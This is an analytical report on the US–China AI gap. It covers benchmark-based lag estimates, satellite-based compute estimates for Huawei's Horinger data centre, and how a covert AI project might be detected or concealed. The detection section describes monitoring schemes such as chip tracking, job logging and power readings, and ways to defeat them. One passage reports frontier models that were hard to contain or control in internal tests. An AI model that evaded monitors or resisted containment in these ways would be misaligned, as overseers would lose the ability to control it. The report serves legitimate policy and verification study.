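A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

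The next step is to find when American models were at the Chinese model's level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In January 2026, Epoch put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

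R1 shows how much the measured gap depends on the starting point. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and it scores 139.3 on the index. The best American model in the autumn of 2024 was OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September, which scores 136.4. The first American model to reach R1's score was o1, in a version dated 17 December, which scores 142.3. Measured from that date, R1 was 34 days behind, but it had not matched o1's score. The last American leader it had matched was o1-mini, and measured from that model's release, R1 was just over four months behind. Epoch appears to count from o1-mini, because counting from o1 would give a gap far below its stated minimum.

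The analyst who writes as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one, because laboratories release models weeks or months apart. Counting from the American model that scored just above it makes the time gap look too short, and counting from the one just below makes it look too long. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. CAISI draws lines of this kind, though drawing them requires assuming that progress between releases is steady.

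The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives R1 a range of 136.9 to 141.2, which overlaps with the ranges for both o1-mini and o1, so the benchmarks cannot show whether R1 was one month behind or four.

An average also hides how the gap changes over time. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. When Epoch published its seven-month average, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the gap by then was more than eight months.

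### The newest estimates

Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from four to eight months. Some compare China with the United States and others compare open-weight models with closed ones, but at the frontier the two comparisons are nearly the same.

| Source | Model tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
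| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The newest measurement, in the last row, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) projected in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

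Released Chinese models seem to have been about half a year behind in 2026, give or take a couple of months. All these figures exclude unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be quite different.

### Which tests produce the gap

V4 Pro's eight-month lag comes mostly from three of the nine benchmarks it took. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than seven on any of the others. Those three make up half the weighting of the nine, because CAISI weights its five subjects equally and two of the three were the only tests V4 took in their subjects. The gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of its hacking tasks and calculated the rest of the score from a statistical model.

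It makes sense to rely on the harder tests, because GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 all scored above 90 per cent in mathematics, which is too close to the maximum to show which model is ahead. But an evaluator who dropped abstract reasoning, or added a second science subject, would have found a shorter lag with the same models.

*Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language news article from takoekino.pro, objected that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's result because two of the benchmarks are private, and that the gap was widest on those two. The article is correct about reproducibility but not quite right about the gap, which was widest on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark CAISI describes as public.

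Evaluators use private tests because developers can train for public ones, and public questions can leak into training data by accident. DeepSeek's V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had almost exactly the same two scores as V4, so the wider gap on PortBench does not show that DeepSeek trained for the public test. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

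Small changes in the set-up also affect the scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a bigger effect than any difference between the models in CAISI's mathematics results. On long tasks, scores also depend on the tools and the limit on text. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not search for the best set-up for each. A foreign military or intelligence service with a serious use for a model would probably do that search.

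### Is CAISI biased?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. According to the article, CAISI's chart of V4 showed a widening gap, while the gap had stayed roughly constant on an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm.

The suspicion is understandable, given how the commerce secretary presented the first DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI had already addressed one form of it in the V4 report, saying that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and not picked them for their results. Some of CAISI's later findings, such as V4's lower costs, were also unwelcome for American companies. UK AISI, using its own tasks, matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same American model as CAISI had, Opus 4.6. This is useful support for CAISI's finding, although the two institutes work together and so are not fully independent.

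The disagreement over the trend may be smaller than it looks. A gap can widen in points but stay the same in months if the leaders are improving faster than before. CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which does not by itself show that the lag is growing. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, after standing at six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also described a narrowing gap between open and closed models, though it took its figure of four to eight months from other organisations' data.

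### Competing on something else

Chinese developers also compete on price and on how many people use their models, which a lag in months doesn't measure. On tasks that both models could solve every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 28 cents. For a company with a lot of routine work, that difference may matter more than several months of progress. The Decoder gives the example of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, which built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one.

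The evidence on use is mixed. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was a better model than DeepSeek's R1 but had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month.

Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, warns against reading too much into these download figures. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that many Americans accept that China trails on benchmarks but assume it must be winning somewhere else, and that they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. She has a point about the frontier, because a popular model is not necessarily advanced. But officials who worry about dependence on Chinese software need the download figures as well as the benchmark scores.

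## Estimating China's computing capacity

Outside analysts estimate a Chinese company's compute, or available computing power, to judge what it may be training in private or could train next year. They start with the buildings and equipment visible in satellite images. The most detailed public example is Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips.

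### From cooling fans to megawatts

The site has three zones: West, South and North. Land clearing began in all of them in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, so the analysts had to work out which ones held AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain that they did this by examining the cooling equipment. Modern AI servers have more than ten times the industry's average power density, and nearly all of that power becomes heat. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the next had no visible cooling, so the analysts excluded that zone. This left two buildings in the West and two in the South.

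They then estimated how much power those four buildings could use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = heat each cooling unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and number of fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The estimate for Horinger was 286 megawatts (MW).

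The true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the method has been more accurate. For a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, it gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

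Epoch can often check its estimates against permits in the United States, but permits are harder to get elsewhere. For Horinger, it checked its estimate of 286 MW against other equipment. The substation suggested 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. These figures are close enough to the estimate to make a twofold error unlikely.

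A finished building may still be idle, so the analysts also looked for signs of operation. One picture showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves between a satellite's recording of one colour and the next. Cars were parked outside one building. Epoch concluded that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026 and expected the last to start in December.

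It also assumed that the racks were about 76 per cent full, which lowered its estimate of the power in use to 170 MW. That percentage is the reported average for the whole Horinger development area, but Huawei's own buildings could be much fuller or emptier.

### From megawatts to chips

The next formula is simple:

number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including overhead

The overhead here covers the other parts of the servers and the network that connects them. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, and different chips use different amounts of power, so Epoch inferred the type from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

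Huawei's sales are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of chip sales states that the Huawei numbers come from third-party analysts. By their estimates, total sales of the 910C had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11 per cent of them. That share is believable for one of Huawei's biggest sites, but it doesn't confirm the count of chips at Horinger.

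To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert each site's chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100. At that ratio, Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger, hence the estimate of 7 per cent. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right, Epoch AI's range for Horinger is about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. An official can therefore be confident that Horinger is far smaller, but shouldn't put much weight on the 7 per cent figure. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The comparison will also soon be out of date, because Epoch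 found that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

At Horinger, China is limited by chips rather than electricity. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do only 40 per cent of the work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can use four or ten times as many chips because its energy is free. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes worse chips than the United States and cannot make as many. Huang also wants to sell chips to China, which gives him a reason to play down the effect of withholding them.

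Even 81,000 may overstate Horinger's capacity, since the figure is based only on peak arithmetic and leaves out everything else that makes a chip useful. ChinaTalk rates the 910C slightly below Nvidia's H20 for training, and the H20 is itself a scaled-down chip designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

### From chips to a training run

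The amount of computing that goes into a model is:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent in a large run, because chips wait for data from one another and some break down.

The table assumes that one laboratory had the whole of Horinger for 100 days and achieved 30 per cent utilisation. It gives the resulting estimate, then shows how that estimate changes if every input is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the error factor Epoch gives for power.

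| Input | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW |
| Power per chip, with overhead | 2.1 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.1 kW |
| Operations per second per chip | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 21% | 30% | 42% |
| Time | 71 days | 100 days | 140 days |
| **Training compute (operations)** | **8 × 10²⁵** | **4 × 10²⁶** | **2 × 10²⁷** |

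The central estimate is more than 100 times the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3. The high estimate is nearly 30 times the low one, even though no single input is off by more than about 40 per cent, because the errors multiply. Five errors of that size give a factor of about 5.4 (1.4 to the fifth power) in each direction.

If the five errors are independent, they are unlikely to all run in the same direction, and some will usually cancel. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of about 2.1, which gives a range of roughly 2 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶. But the errors may not be independent. For example, an analyst who assumes the wrong chip will get both its power and its speed wrong.

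The calculation also assumes that the site only trains one model, which Epoch AI warns against taking for granted. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia and currently intends to use them only to run models for customers. An analyst who put a correct count of those chips into the training formula would get a large number unrelated to DeepSeek's next model.

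### Adding up the whole country

Horinger is only one site, and a national total has to include the chips that China makes, imports legally, smuggles in and rents abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added these up and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague working separately reached nearly the same number by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten, and estimates this uncertain can agree by chance. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027.

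Domestic production should be the easiest part to count. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the factories that make its most advanced ones were running at over 93 per cent of capacity. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. This shortage helps analysts because the scarcest component limits the number of finished chips, however many processors the factories make.

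But some of the silicon in Huawei's chips was not made in China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, supplied Huawei with about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American export rules. Together they had about as much computing power as 1 million H100s. Each 910C contains two dies and each 910B one, so the 1.5 million or so chips in Epoch's sales estimates would have needed about 2.4 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC. Sales up to early 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how much Chinese factories can produce by themselves.

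RAND contrasted those millions of dies with estimates of smuggled chips, which typically ran to tens of thousands. Smugglers avoid leaving records, so the total could be much higher, and ChinaTalk lists smuggling as one of the two main reasons its own range is so wide. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the idea that smuggled chips power Chinese AI absurd. It makes a better point about public tenders, which show what state-owned companies are buying. China Telecom, for instance, recently invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers. Such tenders would not reveal purchases of smuggled chips, however.

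ChinaTalk's other main unknown is rented capacity. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American export rules do not limit how much computing a Chinese customer can rent over the internet. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they track it at all. The Institute for Progress estimated rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than a fifth of its estimate of China's total, and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Satellite images of China will not show this capacity because the chips are in other countries.

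China's legal chip imports depend on the US government, which has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China since January. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A single licensing decision could make even a careful forecast of China's capacity badly wrong.

A count of China's data centres gives their power capacity, which is a reasonable guide to the number of chips only where the cooling shows that a building is full of them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of this capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count came to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 24 gigawatts would supply about 16 million chips, or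 20 years of Huawei's 2025 shipments, so most of the capacity must be used for something else or standing empty. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* argues that much of it is underused, which Everlyn and colleagues call a lazy assumption. Tom's Hardware notes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

### Why compute does not settle capability

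Even an analyst who knew exactly how much compute a Chinese laboratory had used would still need to account for the laboratory's methods, which matter more than most of the errors above.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) scores 179 models with the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory can reach the same ability with about a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier.

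An analyst who thinks a laboratory's methods are a year older than they are will therefore underestimate the laboratory sixfold, as if they had missed five-sixths of its chips. If the methods are misdated by two years, the error is 36-fold. In the Horinger example, the combined uncertainty in all five inputs was a factor of 2.1, and misdating the laboratory's methods by five months produces an error of the same size. Satellites can't help analysts date the methods. The sixfold rate is also an average, and a particular laboratory may be well ahead of it or behind.

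Evidence from a leading American company supports this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability and that public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Horinger, with 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, could do that many in under a month at 30 per cent utilisation. On paper, it is therefore big enough to train most of the year's Claude models one after another, if its users know how.

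Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. o1 scored higher than both because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A ranking based on pretraining loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 above o1.

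If outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude, they probably underestimated how much Anthropic got out of each chip. Analysts who make the same error about China underestimate its models. They start with a low chip count, assume ordinary methods, and conclude that the models must be weak, much as China watchers did before DeepSeek's R1.

The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet put Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a laboratory would need about 19 months to be able to do the same work with a sixteenth of the compute, or less time if it was also adding chips. The institute attributes the shorter lag mainly to distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a broader explanation, that Chinese laboratories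 save compute by following methods American ones have already proved, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The 16-fold estimate may also be wrong. And a national total is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, since many companies share the compute.

### What compute can still bound

A chip count is better for ruling claims out. Even at the top of Epoch's range, Horinger would perform fewer than 10²⁸ operations if every chip ran at its full theoretical speed for a year. A report that someone had trained a model there with more than that in 2026 would almost certainly be false. The limit applies to only one site, and a company could combine several sites or rent more computing capacity abroad. It also doesn't fix a model's ability, because the same number of operations can produce a more capable model as methods improve.

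Compute also limits how many people can use a model. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to keep its capacity for existing members, according to Tom's Hardware. This limit matters for security too, because a government with an excellent hacking model and few chips can run fewer copies at once than a government with a slightly worse model and many chips.

Laboratories also need chips for research, because they test new methods by training models. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip shortage this year could therefore mean fewer new methods next year, though Chinese laboratories can partly make up for it by reading what others publish.

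Construction gives analysts some warning of new computing capacity, as it did of new Soviet missile sites. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the first work on the shell to full operation. In August 2026 only one more was under construction, and Epoch expects it to open in February 2028 and bring the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst can be fairly sure that no other new building there will be running before then. The chips are harder to predict, since Huawei could install better ones than Epoch assumes or fail to make enough to fill the racks.

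## Could a secret AI project be detected?

Testing a model and counting a data centre's cooling towers only work if outsiders can see the model or the building. A government that wanted to hide its best AI work would try to keep both out of sight. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, and the outside world learned its size mainly from two of the people who had run it.

### Biopreparat

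The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, but in 1974 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for microbiology and medicine. The cover was partly true. By 1988 Biopreparat had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. But its 30,000 to 40,000 employees also included scientists who engineered germs to resist antibiotics, and some of its factories could switch from civilian products to weapons in a war. A plant that grows bacteria for medicine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon, so satellite pictures of the buildings proved little.

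The Soviet programme's deadliest known accident happened at Compound 19, a military installation in Sverdlovsk. In April 1979, maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in a vent, and anthrax spores escaped over part of the city. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

American intelligence agencies took months to piece this together. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés reported a germ accident, and it gave more details early the next year. As the reports came in, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from spring 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The agencies already had this evidence but saw little significance in it until they heard rumours of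 an accident.

The Soviets blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. This was believable, because anthrax was endemic to the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, but it did not convince him. Most of it was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. When Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible". The CIA's *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a 1988 memorandum, agreed that the story was plausible but said it did not fit the rest of the intelligence, which pointed to an airborne accident.

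The agencies were right about the cause, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, also let Meselson's team visit. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction.

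Meselson had good reason to be careful, though. In the same years the US government also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation that investigators later found unsubstantiated. Outsiders had no easy way to tell which of the two charges was sound.

Even in the Sverdlovsk case, the agencies had found an accident but not the organisation behind the wider programme. That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist visiting France, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, reached the United States in 1992 and confirmed his account. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek says he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of the work. This slightly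 understates the contribution of Pasechnik, whose information had already led Britain and the United States to press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for inspections.

In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of running a full-scale biological weapons program. Wampler and Blanton judge that even these accusations understated it. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States did not learn the full extent of the operation until 1995, when independent Kazakhstan let Americans visit.

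### What could give an AI project away

A developer could hide an AI project in three ways. It could use a data centre that outsiders don't know about, train a secret model in a known data centre, or make a research advance and not disclose it.

Much of the detailed public work on detecting such projects comes from researchers who study how to enforce international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers chips, training runs and model tests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds 28 ways of checking whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Its staff have drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have reason to hope that detection works, which makes their doubts about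 it more persuasive.

In the table, the rankings out of eight are Scher's order of priority for finding covert projects, based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits. The other ratings come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Sign | What it could reveal | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip flows | Where large amounts of compute have gone | More reliable than looking for secret data centres |
| Power use | What kind of work known chips are doing | Probably difficult if a state is trying to hide it |
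| Communications, hiring and chip rentals | Secret work by people or organisations | Second of eight if the target is already known, third if it is not |
| Interviews with researchers | Whether they have worked on something forbidden | Fourth of eight |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any kind of violation | First of eight, and "likely to be effective" |

These ratings mostly assume that the countries have signed an agreement and let inspectors in. An intelligence agency watching an unwilling country can still intercept messages and recruit informants, but it cannot send auditors.

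### A hidden data centre

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for buildings, partly because only a few companies make advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips at every declared site, then install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Alternatively, new chips could be located by how long they take to answer signals from servers around the world, since a reply takes longer to arrive from farther away. But a country that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer.

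Either method needs a reliable count, and for China there isn't one. ChinaTalk describes its estimate of the country's total as accurate only to within a factor of ten. A secret site as big as Huawei's at Horinger would hold about 3 per cent of the estimated total, so nobody would notice if it were missing from the count.

A secret project could also use many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, could let sites with only about 5,000 chips each contribute to a large run. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, such a site would draw 7.5 megawatts, about 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's current power use. A government would need about 23 of these sites to match Horinger's chips. None would stand out much from above, though the large amount of data they would have to exchange might attract attention.

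In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that a huge military complex in Beijing could conceal a data centre for AGI. He says he looked for signs of large AI computing facilities and found no public evidence of any, but adds that a covert programme would conceal the evidence. That is true, but it means that finding nothing can never count against his theory. The US Air Force made much the same argument in 1960 about Soviet missiles that had not been found. Webster's theory would be more useful if someone who knows data-centre cooling examined the site and said what they would expect to see if it hid a data centre.

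### A hidden model

A company can have a secret model without having a secret building. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they offered the public, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were reportedly debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for their own use. Anyone who judged American AI by its public releases that month would have underestimated it, though the report did not quantify the gap. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, and the lag between the two countries' released models does not show which country is holding back more capability.

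Axios learned of this from insiders, which fits the high rating given to whistleblowers. But a Chinese researcher who talked to a foreign government would risk far more than an American employee who talks to reporters and may lose their job.

Without an informant, outsiders would have to work out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records every job its chips perform and inspectors check the record, for instance by rerunning some of the jobs. If the unexplained hours are too few for a large training run, no such run took place.

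The check has to be very thorough. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of what Horinger could compute in 100 days, the remaining 5 per cent would be enough to train DeepSeek's V3 about six times, on the central estimate of Horinger's capacity. Rerunning jobs also requires a data centre that both countries trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could instead measure power use, because training and answering customers' questions use electricity in different patterns, but an operator who knows they are watching can disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think the method might work if inspectors could look at the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like in the power readings.

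They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger updates that chips must share during training. The group could therefore run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to get into the building and keep monitoring it afterwards.

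Access to a site may not be enough to reveal a secret project. Before inspectors toured four Biopreparat sites in 1991, staff stripped the laboratories of equipment and sterilised the production tanks. An AI company could move a model's files much faster. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by letting members demand an inspection at short notice, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. He also suggests stationing auditors permanently at AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

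### A hidden research advance

New methods are the hardest of the three to detect, and they can matter more than chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 had needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable".

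A laboratory can rarely be sure from small experiments that a new method works. Many methods that do well in them fail at larger scale, and some of the most important show their full value only in large training runs. A laboratory could therefore find a new method without anyone noticing, but then need thousands of chips to learn whether it works. By that point it would also have a model to hide. The number of chips that frontier research needs is not publicly established, so outsiders can't say how long an advance would stay hidden.

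Agencies can also track AI researchers. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for a large agency to follow the most important. It could look for unusual hiring or notice when a productive group stops publishing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific papers systematically to check on nuclear programmes. Tracking researchers will work less well as AI systems take over more of the research, because AI systems don't have careers that an agency can follow. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

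That leaves informants. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Pasechnik and Alibek show how much one well-placed person can reveal, but Biopreparat was fifteen years old and had tens of thousands of employees when Pasechnik defected. A government may have to wait years for such an informant, and a tip about an AI model would be out of date within months.

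### Deterrence that depends on seeing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a prominent proposal for keeping the peace, in which governments deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The proposal assumes that governments can find one another's projects.

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that a country that built it could dominate all others if it kept control, or endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and says that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.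 Rivals' responses could escalate from espionage to covert interference, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes, though the paper says strikes would probably be unnecessary.

A government cannot sabotage a foreign AI project it has not found, and to act in time, it also needs to know how close the project is to success. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites would readily spot a giant American superintelligence project in the desert, and that most AI companies would be easy to spy on. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the buried centre would be hard to cool or expand.

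These arguments are good for one enormous site but weaker if the dangerous project looks ordinary. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radioactive traces, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities. A saboteur would have to know which of them mattered. Even Horinger, which is far from the world's largest site, is big enough on paper to train a leading model.

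Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly because, without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. A secret project that could escape a treaty could also escape sabotage, so they come close to making this objection themselves.

They answer that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. A country with nothing to hide could avoid an attack by proving that its data centres only served customers. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, reading code on the spot and reporting only whether the site was building something dangerous. Countries have agreed to be monitored before. Scher notes that nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring.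 However, the fear of sabotage would also give a country with a secret project a stronger reason to conceal it.

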